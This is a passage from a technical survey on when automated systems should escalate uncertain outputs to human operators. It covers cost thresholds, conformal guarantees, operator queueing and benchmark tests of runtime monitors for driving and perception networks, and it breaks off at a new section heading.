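Developers can estimate p by counting past cases with similar confidence and the same kind of conflict. Where such cases are rare, they can use Bayes' rule:

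odds of being right after the conflict = odds before it × (share of right readings that conflict / share of wrong readings that conflict)

Before the rule is checked, the odds that a reading is right are 960 to 40, or 24. The rule conflicts with 5 of the 960 right readings and 25 of the 40 wrong ones, so a conflict is 1/120 as likely when the reading is right as when it is wrong. A conflict therefore lowers the odds to 0.2 and p to 0.17. If the same ratio held at a confidence of 0.999, a conflict would lower p to 0.89. The system should then escalate if the threshold is 0.98 but not if it is 0.73.

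*Removable Defects* cites a proof by Cortes and colleagues (2016) that, when the choice of models is restricted, a threshold on the model's own confidence does not select the best set of cases to reject. It concludes that the detector must be a separate function, such as a rule check.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold p lies. If the threshold is 0.8, the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. Errors in estimating p therefore do harm mainly when they put a case on the wrong side of the threshold.

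### Other ways to choose

Organisations often can't put a price on an error, so designers also use other kinds of limits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a network gives 10,000 answers: 9,000 with p = 0.995, 600 with 0.95, 300 with 0.80 and 100 with 0.30. It makes 205 errors. The system escalates the answers with the lowest p first, and can escalate a random part of a group.

| Way of choosing | Escalated | Errors among the answers kept |
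|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule, threshold 0.98 | 1,000 | 45 of 9,000 (0.5%) |
| Chow's rule, threshold 0.73 | 100 | 135 of 9,900 (1.4%) |
| Withhold at most 1% of right answers | 184 | 118 of 9,816 (1.2%) |
| At most 1% errors among answers kept | 290 | 97 of 9,710 (1.0%) |
| Budget of 250 reviews | 250 | 105 of 9,750 (1.1%) |

The cap on withheld correct answers limits how much recall the system loses. It suits a system that erases flagged answers because nobody can review them in time. If a reviewer restores 90% of the correct answers that were flagged, the system loses only a tenth as much recall, so it can flag far more cases under the same limit on lost recall.

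Selective classification aims to limit the error rate among the answers a system keeps. Developers try thresholds on a sample with known answers and choose the most permissive one that meets the limit. Because a small sample can look good by luck, they apply the limit to a pessimistic estimate of the error rate. If the system keeps 300 sample answers and none is wrong, the developers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce no errors in 300 answers only 4.9% of the time. With one error, they would need about 470 kept answers for the same confidence. If they try many thresholds on one sample, they need a more pessimistic estimate. Geifman and El-Yaniv used this approach in 2017 to reach near-zero error rates on a photograph classification test that allows five guesses per image, as Zellinger and Thomson (2025) note in *Fail Fast, or Ask*.

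Conformal risk control extends the conformal prediction described earlier from sets of answers to other kinds of loss. Let the loss be 1 when the system keeps a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. With n sample cases, developers choose the most permissive threshold that satisfies

(number of kept errors in the sample + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

With 999 cases and a target of 2%, the threshold may let through at most 19 errors. The guarantee limits the wrong answers the system keeps as a share of all cases, so if the system keeps only half its answers, up to 4% of those could be wrong and the guarantee would still hold. Developers can also count each missed true case as the loss, so that the guarantee limits lost recall.

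With a fixed budget, the threshold depends on how many reviews the operators can do. *Abstaining Classification* describes a model by Pietraszek that minimises the cost of errors while keeping the share of rejected cases below a set value. The budget also implies a value for one more review. In the table, the last cases to get a review have p = 0.80, so at an error cost of 100, another perfect review of such a case would save 20. If a review costs only 2, the organisation has too few reviewers.

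### When conditions shift

Developers tune a threshold on old data, but the p that corresponds to a given score can change. In the newly built district from the previous section, where the rule is often wrong, the network is right in 86% of conflicts, compared with 33% in the old data. At a threshold of 0.73, it was worth reviewing the old conflicts, but it isn't worth reviewing the new ones. The share of cases in conflict also rises from 5.8% to 22.4%. A monitor with unchanged settings therefore sends almost four times as many cases to the operators, and most of them are false alarms.

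Statistical guarantees fail in the same situation, because they assume that new cases resemble the sample. Budgets have a different weakness, which is that a cutoff that flagged 10% of last year's cases may flag 30% of this year's. Recomputing the cutoff every day keeps the workload steady, but on days with unusually many errors, more of them pass without review.

The system may also lack the evidence to detect a shift. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that learns from expert reviews how far to trust its own answers. It learns whether an answer was right only when it sends the case to an expert. If a few lucky reviews make a confidence level look reliable, the system stops escalating cases at that level and never gets the data that would correct the mistake. Their method therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of accuracy,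 which rises towards the observed rate as reviews accumulate. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, recommend the simpler safeguard of full human review for a random sample of cases.

Saketos and colleagues tested their method in simulations with mathematical and medical questions. They measured a model's confidence on each question by how many of its 20 answers matched. On the medical questions, this agreement predicted accuracy poorly. Even when all 20 answers matched, the two models in the main tests were right only 79% and 68% of the time. A policy that treated the agreement as a true probability had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of the best learning policy. The same policy did fairly well on the mathematical questions, where agreement predicted accuracy better.

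### How long callers wait

A well-chosen threshold is no use if every operator is busy. Suppose one operator needs a minute per request on average and can therefore clear 60 an hour. The standard single-server model makes these assumptions:

- Requests arrive independently of one another, at a constant average rate.
- Review times vary at random around the average, following an exponential distribution.
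- The operator works without breaks and takes requests in order of arrival.
- Nobody gives up waiting, and the queue has had time to settle into a steady pattern.

Let ρ be the arrival rate divided by the clearing rate, which is also the share of time the operator is busy. On average, a new request finds ρ / (1 − ρ) others ahead of it, including the one under review. Each takes a minute, so:

average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × 1 minute

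| Requests an hour | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 67% | 2 minutes |
| 50 | 83% | 5 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 19 minutes |
| 59 | 98% | 59 minutes |
| 60 or more | 100% | grows without limit |

If a change of threshold raises requests from 40 to 57 an hour, an increase of 43%, the average wait becomes more than nine times as long. At 66 requests an hour, the backlog grows by about six an hour. If every review took exactly one minute, the average wait at rates below 60 requests an hour would halve, because occasional long reviews cause much of the queue.

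Sharing a queue helps. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, uses a call-centre formula, Erlang C, to estimate how many remote operators a fleet of automated vehicles needs. For N operators and a workload A (the arrival rate divided by one operator's clearing rate), it gives the probability that a caller has to wait:

P(wait) = X / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(N−1)/(N−1)! + X), where X = (A^N / N!) × N / (N − A)

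With one operator and 40 requests an hour, 67% of requests have to wait, and the average wait is 2 minutes. If two operators share a queue of 80 requests an hour, 53% have to wait, and the average wait falls to 0.8 minutes. At 114 requests an hour, the average wait is about 9 minutes with a shared queue, compared with 19 if each operator has a separate queue of 57 an hour.

### Simultaneous requests

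These figures assume that requests arrive independently, but automated systems often fail together. An error in a shared map can trigger conflicts in many cars at once. If ten requests reach an idle operator at the same moment, the last waits nine minutes and the average wait is four and a half. If requests always come in groups of ten and the groups arrive at random, the average wait at 40 requests an hour is 15.5 minutes instead of 2, although the operator's total workload is the same.

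Goodall's estimates show the same effect on a larger scale. He assumes that an automated car needs help once every 397 hours of driving, the rate at which Waymo's cars disengaged in California in 2018, and that each request takes five minutes. On those assumptions, 19,072 operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States. But if the approximately 147,000 vehicles on the road in Boston at any moment all requested help at once, the last ones would wait about 35 minutes, even if every operator in the country served only Boston. The later section on incidents describes an actual robotaxi backlog in 2025.

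Some designs deliberately create groups of requests. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) analyses "look-ahead assistance", in which a car that predicts trouble ahead simulates several possible futures and sends them all to remote operators before reaching it. This gives operators time to answer, but one car's difficulty occupies many of them at once. Daw and his co-authors still found remote support substantially more efficient than a safety driver in every car.

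*Introducing ROADS* (2025), a comparison of remote-control methods at road works, found that one operator could handle several requests together within limits, though the operators studied were alert and rested. The paper also examines how long a vehicle can go without attention, which is a separate limit on parallel work.

### Thresholds that follow the queue

The threshold should fall as the queue grows, because delay is one of the costs in Chow's rule. Suppose each minute of waiting costs 1, with the other costs as before. The threshold is then 0.93 when the operator is free and drops by 0.01 for each request ahead in the queue. With 20 requests ahead, it is 0.73.

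This calculation leaves out the delay that a new request causes for later ones. Saketos and colleagues account for it by comparing the expected cost of an error with the full marginal cost of an escalation, including its effect on the future queue. In their model, when at most one review finishes per time step, the cost of clearing b waiting requests is proportional to b(b + 1). Clearing 20 requests therefore costs nearly four times as much as clearing ten. In their main simulations, an error cost 1, a review 0.25 and each waiting request 0.03 per step. Without a queue, Chow's threshold would be 0.75. When experts finish a review in only 35% of steps, the best threshold never exceeds 0.69 and falls further as requests pile up. The model assumes that experts are always right, so real thresholds should be lower still.

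Content moderation has the same problem on a vast scale. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. They criticise the usual practice of sending a person every post that scores between two fixed thresholds, which overloads reviewers in busy periods and leaves them idle in quiet ones while errors pass. They propose sending a post for review only if the expected harm of an automatic decision exceeds a delay penalty that rises with the number of similar posts waiting. The expected harm depends on how long people will keep viewing the post, since a review achieves nothing once everyone has seen it. In simulations, this method did substantially better than rules that ignored congestion.

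### Tests of escalation policies

Three recent tests examine parts of this theory. None uses conflicts between a network and a rule, and none involves an operator responding live.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested a confidence threshold. JEV is a commercial service that picks the better of two answers and gives a probability for each, without an explanation. When its confidence was below the threshold, the system passed the pair to GPT-6 Astra, a stronger and far more expensive OpenAI model. Using 96 pairs, the researchers chose the lowest threshold that lost no more than two percentage points of accuracy compared with GPT-6 Astra alone. They fixed this threshold at 0.90 before testing it on the benchmarks RewardBench, which mostly contains ordinary comparisons, and JudgeBench, which requires harder reasoning. For a further live test on new material, they used 100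 labelled pairs from each of two sources to choose stricter thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99.

| Test | Pairs | Escalated | JEV alone | JEV with escalation | GPT-6 Astra alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 1,340 | 25% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| JudgeBench | 270 | 65% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% |
| New material, live | 570 | 74% | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% |

The policy kept its accuracy on harder material by escalating more cases. A program acting as the second judge can handle the increase, but a team of people who planned to review 25% of cases could not review 74%.

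The test also shows how a tuned threshold can fail. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the second judge instead, the same procedure produced a threshold of 0.70, which gained 0.8 points on RewardBench but lost 4.8 on JudgeBench, more than twice the two-point limit. Only 32 of the 96 tuning pairs had come from JudgeBench. In repeated simulations, thresholds chosen by their measured loss exceeded the limit 40% to 50% of the time. Applying the limit to a pessimistic estimate of the loss reduced this to about 5% with 96 labelled pairs, and using separate thresholds for the two benchmarks reduced it to 0.6%.

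No threshold helps if confidence is unrelated to accuracy. JEV's confidence was no better than chance at identifying its errors when it judged long answers without a reference text. Its confidence was also less informative when the wrong answer was more elaborately written than the right one. Escalation also cannot correct errors that both judges make. GPT-6 Astra made 15 of JEV's 75 errors on JudgeBench.

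Zellinger and Thomson's "Fail Fast, or Ask" uses something closer to a review budget. They gave 500 difficult mathematics questions to reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Longer working tends to mean a harder question, so the system sent the questions with the longest working to a human expert. To escalate 10% of questions, for example, it set the cutoff at the length that 10% of them exceeded.

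Escalating 7.5% of the questions cut Qwen3 235B's error rate from 3% to under 1% on the questions it kept. This evidence is thin because the model made only 14 errors in total and the improvement rests on about ten questions. DeepSeek R1's accuracy rose from 94% to 97% when it escalated 20% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 did not improve, so the length of a model's reasoning is not a dependable signal for every model.

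Zellinger and Thomson assume that the human expert answers instantly and never errs, and say that later work should model human errors. By a rough calculation, if the expert erred on 5% of the escalated questions, the whole system's error rate would be at most 1.3%. If the expert erred on 20%, which is conceivable for the hardest questions, it could reach 2.4%, and most of the benefit would be lost. Response time also matters, because at 1,000 questions an hour, a 7.5% escalation rate means 75 requests an hour, more than the operator in the queueing example can clear.

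To save time, the researchers also put a faster model before the reasoning model. It could answer a question, pass it to the reasoning model or send it straight to the expert. With the fast model handling 60% of questions, response times fell by almost 40% for Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1, but average accuracy fell by about 6%. The time saving was smaller than expected from simple arithmetic because the remaining questions were harder and the reasoning model spent longer on each. Similarly, if a system escalates only difficult cases to people, the average review will probably take longer than for an ordinary case, and a staffing plan based on ordinary cases will underestimate the time needed.

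Tan and colleagues tested whether predicted disagreement is a good basis for calling a person. Their system chooses which of ten aspects of a scientific paper, such as originality or clarity, a human should assess, rather than which papers need a human. A language model scored every aspect of 3,408 conference submissions, and a second program combined those scores with a few human judgements to predict each paper's average rating. The human judgements came from existing reviews, which a language model had converted into scores.

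The most successful rule multiplied how much an aspect matters for the final rating by how much of the human judgement remains uncertain once the machine's score is known. With three aspects per paper, its predictions came within 0.013 rating points of those based on all ten. With two aspects, picking those with the largest predicted gap between human and machine gave an average error 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than this rule, roughly as bad as picking at random.

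The reason is that a large disagreement can be predictable. If a model always scores clarity two points too high, the gap is large, but a program can subtract two points without asking anyone. A person adds information only where the machine's score leaves the human judgement in doubt. This suggests that a conflict detector should not rank cases by the size of the conflict alone. A recurring conflict with one outdated map entry may produce a high score every time, but an operator has nothing to add after the first review. The analogy is limited because the study measured gaps between scores, not broken rules.

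The rule for choosing aspects worked fairly well when the researchers trained it on papers from 2019 and tested it on papers from 2021, but it never selected ethics, because only 2% to 4% of the reviews discussed it. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations name some matters that a person must always check. A threshold tuned on past data could miss rare but serious conflicts in the same way.

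### Acting first and asking second

At 50 km/h, a car covers about 1.7 kilometres during a two-minute wait. While it waits it still has to do something, so the designer must choose between continuing on the network's answer and switching to a fallback. Switching first is better when:

expected cost of the fallback during the wait < (1 − p) × harm if the network is wrong

In the road sign case, p is 0.17 after the conflict. If the harm of driving at 80 on a residential street is 100, the expected harm of trusting the network is 83. The harm of holding the speed at 50 might be 1, from lost time. The car should slow down at once, and the operator can then decide whether to lift the restriction.

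*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Simplex design, in which a learned controller normally runs the machine while a monitor watches for unsafe behaviour or broken constraints. If the monitor detects either, it hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified mathematically. Safety depends on the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, so the learned controller can be too complex to verify. The paper proposes this design as one layer of a larger plan and reports no tests.

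The monitor must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still stop the car in time. Braking firmly from 50 km/h takes about 19 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car may travel another 1.4 metres before the switch, so the switch must happen about 21 metres before an obstacle at the latest. Waiting five seconds for an operator adds the 70 metres calculated earlier, for a total of about 91 metres. If the monitor detects the problem 150 metres away, there is time to call an operator before braking, but at 60 metres the car must brake first. A later section covers how long people take to respond.

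A monitor can be much simpler than the network it checks. *Removable Defects* argues that recognising a task as out of scope is far easier than solving it. In its model, the evidence a detector needs grows only with the logarithm of the required reliability, so cutting the miss rate from 1% to 0.01% doubles the evidence needed. This assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, which ten camera frames of the same dirty sign are not.

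Stopping is not always a safe fallback. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a level crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going. An aircraft in flight cannot stop. If the network on a motorway has a 10% chance of being wrong, and an error would cause a harm of 100, continuing has an expected harm of 10. If the expected harm is 60 for stopping in the lane and 5 for slowing down while staying in it, the car should slow down. The best fallback therefore depends on where the machine is, and proof that a controller always stops in time doesn't show that stopping was the right action.

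Fallbacks can also cause trouble when they work as designed. Goodall mentions an automated vehicle that somebody immobilised by placing a traffic cone on its hood, and notes that passengers cannot drive a vehicle away if it has no steering wheel. If a faulty map update makes hundreds of cars stop and call for help at once, each stop may be safe, but together the cars block the streets and overload the operators. Operators could group requests that share a cause, so that a single decision about the map releases every affected car. Letting a waiting car creep to the kerb without permission would also make a long queue less dangerous.

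## Benchmark tests of hand-written checks

The cost rules in the previous section depend on how often a flagged case is an error, which can't be derived from theory. Researchers usually estimate this rate by running a check over recorded data and inspecting the cases it flags. These tests involve no operator, and in most of them nothing happens after the flag.

### Model assertions

In ordinary software, an assertion is a line of code that raises an alarm if a condition that should always be true is false. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to neural networks. A model assertion is a function that takes the inputs and outputs of one or more networks and returns a severity score. A score of 0 means the check found nothing. Only the ranking of the scores matters, so a score of 4 need not mean an error is twice as likely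 as a score of 2.

One check compares a car's camera with its LIDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Each sensor has its own network, which draws boxes around the vehicles in that sensor's data. In the example code, the score is the number of LIDAR boxes that no camera box overlaps. If the LIDAR network finds four vehicles and the camera boxes overlap three of them, the score is 1. A vehicle that only the camera network finds adds nothing to the score.

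Another check detects flickering boxes. A real car rarely vanishes for a fraction of a second, so the check fires when a box disappears from a video and soon comes back. The developer sets a time window and allows one change within it, either an appearance or a disappearance. A car that drives into view therefore passes, while a box that appears, disappears and appears again within the window fails.

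The same template works for heart recordings. European cardiology guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal to diagnose atrial fibrillation, a common heart condition. The check therefore fires when a network's label switches from one rhythm to another and back within 30 seconds.

Each of the six checks took at most 60 lines of code. To measure their precision, Kang and colleagues drew 50 random flagged cases per check and inspected them by hand.

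| What triggers the check | Flagged cases in which the network was wrong |
|---|---|
| A face in TV news changes identity, gender or hair colour within a scene | 50 of 50 |
| A heart-rhythm label switches and switches back within 30 seconds | 50 of 50 |
| Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 50 of 50 |
| Camera and LIDAR boxes disagree | 49 of 50 |
| A vehicle box flickers | 48 of 50 |
| A vehicle box appears only briefly | 44 of 50 |

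Precision therefore ranged from 88% to 100%. The eight false alarms in the last two rows all came from the helper code that decides which boxes in successive frames belong to the same vehicle. An engineer could fix that code without changing the network.

These figures are impressive for such short programs, but the samples are small. A check with a true precision of 94% would still be right on 50 out of 50 flags about one time in twenty. The test conditions also favoured the checks. The TV footage came from a research group that already knew it was problematic, and the vehicle detectors were weak. Before any retraining, the camera network scored 10.6 out of 100 on the driving data, on a standard measure of how well a detector finds and places objects. A flag is more likely to be correct when the network makes many errors, so the same check on a better network would probably raise a larger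 share of false alarms.

### What precision leaves out

Inspecting flagged cases can't show how many errors a check missed. Suppose a network draws 10,000 boxes and a check flags 100 of them, 96 correctly. The check's precision is 96%, but its recall is 80% if the network made 120 errors in all and about 5% if it made 2,000. To estimate recall, somebody has to inspect boxes that the check did not flag. If 10 out of 200 random unflagged boxes were wrong, the check would have missed about 495 errors, and its recall would be about 16%.

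These checks look for instability or disagreement, so they can miss steady errors. A check for flickering won't catch a car that the network never detects, and a check for switching won't catch a heart-rhythm network that gives the wrong label for a whole recording. Comparing the camera and LIDAR networks won't reveal a pedestrian that both overlook. Steady errors may well be more dangerous, since a flickering box at least alerts the car's software some of the time.

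### Errors made with high confidence

Kang and colleagues also tested whether the checks caught errors that a confidence threshold would let through. For each of the three checks on traffic video, they took the ten highest-confidence errors it caught and ranked them by confidence against all the boxes the network had drawn. The checks caught errors at around the 94th percentile of confidence. A team that reviewed boxes from lowest to highest confidence would have to look at about 94% of them before reaching such an error.

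This is good evidence that checks and confidence thresholds can catch different errors, which was only an assumption in the road sign example. It is of little use for estimating how common confident errors are, because the ranking covered only the most confident ones, in a single task. Percentiles are also relative, so a box at the 94th percentile need not have a confidence of 0.94.

Flickering leaves no confidence to compare with a threshold, because the network draws no box in the frame where the car vanishes. Kang and colleagues instead used the average confidence of the boxes in the surrounding frames. Unlike a confidence threshold, a rule about what should be in the frame can flag an object that the network missed.

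The researchers used the flags to retrain networks. For the traffic video, their program filled in missing boxes from neighbouring frames and trained the network on 1,000 frames, 750 of which had triggered the flicker check. The detection score rose from 34.4 to 49.9 without any new human labels. The researchers suggest that a flag could also shut down an autopilot, but acknowledge that they had not thoroughly evaluated the checks in real-time systems.

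### Fuzzy rules about operating conditions

Later monitors extend the method to cases where it is hard to write down what a wrong answer looks like. One approach describes the conditions in which a network tends to fail. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor from fuzzy rules of the form "if the conditions resemble this example, expect the detector to miss something". The conditions include weather, type of street, time of day, brightness and contrast. The rules are readable, but they are not hand-written, because an algorithm learns them from past errors.

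Each rule has a typical example at its centre, and resemblance to it falls with distance:

resemblance = 1 / (1 + distance² / spread²)

An image that matches the example exactly scores 1, one at a distance equal to the spread scores 0.5, and one twice as far away scores 0.2. Training on about 6,100 street photographs produced ten rules. Two of them predicted failure, one for very dark city streets on clear nights and the other for certain overcast city scenes by day. A person can read these rules and decide where the car shouldn't drive itself. But the rules don't contradict any particular answer, so an operator who receives a flag learns only that the conditions are bad.

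As a run-time monitor, the system did poorly. Salvi and colleagues report three quantities, each as a share of all images: errors that the monitor flagged (the safety gain), errors that it missed (the residual hazard), and needless flags (the availability cost). The flag's recall and precision follow from them:

recall = safety gain / (safety gain + residual hazard)

precision = safety gain / (safety gain + availability cost)

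| Monitor | Recall of the flag | Precision of the flag | Needless flags per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 4% | 55% | 14 |
| Neural network | 7% | 40% | 50 |
| Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier | 39% | 47% | 208 |
| Decision tree | 47% | 48% | 206 |
| Random flags | 51% | 46% | 236 |

The fuzzy monitor raised few false alarms because it rarely raised an alarm at all. It caught none of the errors that Salvi and colleagues counted as hazardous, meaning those that could lead to a collision with a stopped car. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have matched it on these errors and had no false alarms. Salvi and colleagues nonetheless claim in their abstract that the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than competing monitors did.

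Salvi and colleagues attribute the low gain to the test images, which came only from conditions that had already passed the rules, so little danger remained. That is plausible for hazardous errors, which affected about 0.5% of images, but it doesn't explain the result for errors in general, since the detector missed something in roughly 40% of these images. The comparison is also rough, because the reported figures imply an overall error rate of 40% to 47% depending on the monitor, and the detector's error rate shouldn't vary with the monitor used.

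### Temporal rules over learned representations

A flicker check is a rule about order in time. Temporal logic is a general language for writing such rules, with operators like "always", "eventually" and "until". An engineer can write "the gripper always holds the object until it reaches the box". The hard part is telling from a camera image whether the gripper is holding anything.

Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, avoid training a special detector for each such condition. The engineer supplies reference photographs of it instead. A pretrained network turns every image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar scenes close together. The condition counts as true when the current image is close enough to a reference:

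distance(current image, nearest reference image) ≤ threshold

In one example, the rule requires the gripper to always be empty. Over four frames, the distance to the reference images of an empty gripper rises steadily, from 0.327 to 0.374, then 0.403, then 0.427. With a threshold of 0.409, the rule is violated at the fourth frame, when the robot grasps the object. The amount by which the distance exceeds the threshold can serve as a severity score.

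Kapoor and colleagues set the threshold in two ways. The first picks the value with the best F1 score on sample runs. The second uses conformal prediction to favour recall. Among the frames in each sample run where the condition was true, it finds the one least like the reference and records its distance from the reference. With 40 sample runs and a 10% error level, it sets the threshold at the 37th smallest of these distances. If new runs resemble the sample runs, then in at least 90% of them the monitor will recognise every frame where the condition is true.

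In a simulated driving task, the conformal threshold, which is meant to be more cautious, raised recall for "the car has reached its goal" from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. It did not improve recall for "the car is near the obstacle", which matters more for safety. Recall there fell from 0.94 to 0.92, and precision rose from 0.69 to 0.70.

The method also worked fairly well on recordings of real robot arms. Across five tasks, its average F1 score was 0.81, compared with 0.39 for a small vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, and it recovered the correct order of steps in four of the five. Five recordings is a very small sample, and the gap may be smaller with a current model, since Qwen2-VL-2B dates from 2024. In the recording where the method got the order wrong, the pretrained network gave the steps similar embeddings. More generally, if a robot's controller and its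 monitor both rely on the same embedding, a scene may mislead both, and the monitor would miss the shared errors described in the theory of detection.

### Checking a driving model's reasoning against its trajectory

Some recent driving models produce a statement that a monitor can check. Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA, writes a short explanation such as "nudge left due to the trash bin" and then outputs a trajectory, its planned path for the next 6.4 seconds. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) treats the explanation as a rule that the trajectory should obey. The two conflict if, for example, the explanation is that the car will keep its lane but the trajectory turns into the curb.

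An explanation must be sound before it can serve as a rule. Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of explanations and trajectories from simulated drives, and human annotators judged 50 of the explanations unreliable. Most of these described something the camera images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. The main analysis uses the other 100 pairs.

| Trajectory | Conflicts with the explanation | Matches the explanation | Total |
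|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Safe | 19 | 72 | 91 |

People assigned the labels in this table, so it shows how useful conflict would be if a monitor detected it perfectly. Such a monitor would catch 7 of the 9 unsafe trajectories, a recall of 78%, but 19 of its 26 alarms would be false. Conflict is still informative, since 27% of the conflicting plans were unsafe, compared with 3% of the matching ones. Because there were only nine unsafe cases, the true recall could plausibly be as low as 40%.

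False alarms would be a far greater problem on the road. Yu and colleagues chose varied scenes, and 9% of the plans were unsafe. Suppose instead that one plan in 1,000 is unsafe and that the monitor still flags 7/9 of unsafe plans and 19/91 of safe ones. Out of 100,000 plans, it would flag about 78 unsafe and 20,900 safe ones, so only about one alarm in 270 would be genuine. The model can produce ten plans a second. At that rate the monitor would average about two false alarms a second, too many for any operator to review, although many would come in bursts from the same scene.

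No consistency check could catch the two unsafe plans that matched their explanations, or many of the cases in which the model misreads the scene and plans accordingly. Eight of the 50 pairs with unreliable explanations had unsafe trajectories, nearly as many as among the 100 pairs with reliable explanations. A deployed monitor would receive both kinds of pairs, without labels showing which explanations were reliable.

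### Can a program detect these conflicts?

Yu and colleagues tested several automatic monitors. The hand-written one converts the explanation into standard actions using 200 phrases, converts the trajectory into the same set of actions using speed and curvature limits, and compares the two lists. It found only 35% of the conflicts, and 41% of its flags were correct. Exact matching works poorly here because drivers can describe a lane change in many ways.

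The other monitors give the explanation and the trajectory to a language model, which scores their consistency from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises a flag. The scores depended heavily on what information this judge received. In the example with the trash bin, the car moved left relative to the centre of the lane, from 0.96 metres right of it to 0.54 metres left. But because the road curved right, the planned path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, which seems to contradict "nudge left". The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, flagged the plan when it saw only raw positions and accepted it when it also received positions relative to the lane.

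The comparison included two monitors that ignore the explanation. One is a hand-written rule that fires when another road user is in the area the car could reach in two seconds. The other, SelfOracle, looks for unusual camera images.

| Monitor | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | False alarms (of 91 safe plans) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels of conflict | 7 | 19 |
| Hand-written phrase matching | 2 | 20 |
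| Hand-written two-second rule | 4 | 33 |
| SelfOracle (better of two versions) | 3 | 16 |
| Opus 5.5 with raw positions | 5 | 28 |
| Opus 5.5 with lane positions | 7 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with lane positions | 7 | 21 |
| JEV with lane positions | 7 | 38 |

The best judge did about as well as the human labels when it had lane positions. On a separate set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, the language-model monitors flagged 7 to 10, and lane positions gave no clear advantage.

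Speed is a further obstacle. Phrase matching takes about 2 milliseconds, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with lane positions typically took 3.75 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 52 metres. JEV, the judging service from the tests of escalation policies, answered in about 0.1 seconds, nearly fast enough for ten plans a second, but it raised about twice as many false alarms as Opus 5.5. Yu and colleagues have no response times for Opus 5.5 because they ran it through a batch service.

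The threshold gives some control over false alarms. If only a score of 1 raises a flag, 77% to 88% of the flags from the lane-aware monitors mark real conflicts, but the monitors find only 27% to 42% of the conflicts. Yu and colleagues suggest this setting for disruptive responses such as a fallback, and a looser one for minor ones such as logging a plan for later review. Another option is to wait for two flags in a row. With the small open model Qwen3.5-4B as the judge, this raised precision from 0.58 to 0.88 but reduced recall from 0.88 to 0.60. These figures measure how well the flags detect conflicts, not unsafe plans. All the tests used recorded plans, so they don't show whether acting on the flags would make driving safer.

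### From on-board monitor to remote operator

The Connected Dependability Cage does link such monitors to a person. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, describe a car with two on-board monitors and a remote control centre:

- The function monitor compares the objects that several perception networks report within a safety zone around the car. The size of the zone depends on the car's speed and steering angle. If the reports differ too much, it raises a flag.
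- The anomaly monitor flags camera scenes unlike the training data.
- On a flag, the car can exclude an inconsistent network, switch to a simpler perception program that uses fixed geometric rules, or make an emergency stop. It also records the sensor data for retraining.
- If the car can't resolve the problem, it alerts an operator, who takes over responsibility for safety. The operator can change the driving mode, stop the car, drive it remotely or send someone to the scene. Responsibility returns to the car only when the operator confirms that the problem is over.

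The researchers tested the monitors separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. For the function monitor, they placed a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified the picture as a truck, while the LIDAR network found no vehicle. The monitor flagged the conflict and the car made an emergency stop. The design uses a majority vote among networks, but two networks that disagree cannot form a majority, so this test could not show the car excluding the faulty network and driving on.

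In the test of the anomaly monitor, a person lay in the road. The monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and triggered an emergency stop. After the researchers retrained the system on the recording, the perception network recognised a pedestrian, and the monitor neither raised a flag nor triggered an emergency stop. This is the intended behaviour, but the car's ordinary planning software must now stop for the person, and the published results do not cover that step.

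| Link in the chain | Evidence from the car park |
|---|---|
| Disagreement or unfamiliar scene to flag | One staged scene for each monitor |
| Flag to emergency stop | Worked in both scenes |
| Flag to rule-based perception | Not validated |
| Alert to operator's decision | No measurement of any response |

Aslam and colleagues call this a qualitative assessment and plan quantitative tests on public roads. The two staged scenes don't provide an estimate of precision or recall. Precision matters because a car that stopped for every cardboard box would often need help. The control centre displayed live camera and LIDAR data during the tests. An operator who saw the camera image would probably recognise the picture on the box at a glance, but nobody measured how long this would take or tested whether the operator would then send the car around the box or keep it stopped.

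## Benchmark tests of detectors learned from rules and past errors

An engineer who writes a check by hand has to know in advance what a mistake looks like. A program can instead learn to detect mistakes, either from rules that a correct answer must obey or from the network's past errors. Researchers have tested both approaches on recorded or simulated data, without human operators.

### Abductive reflection

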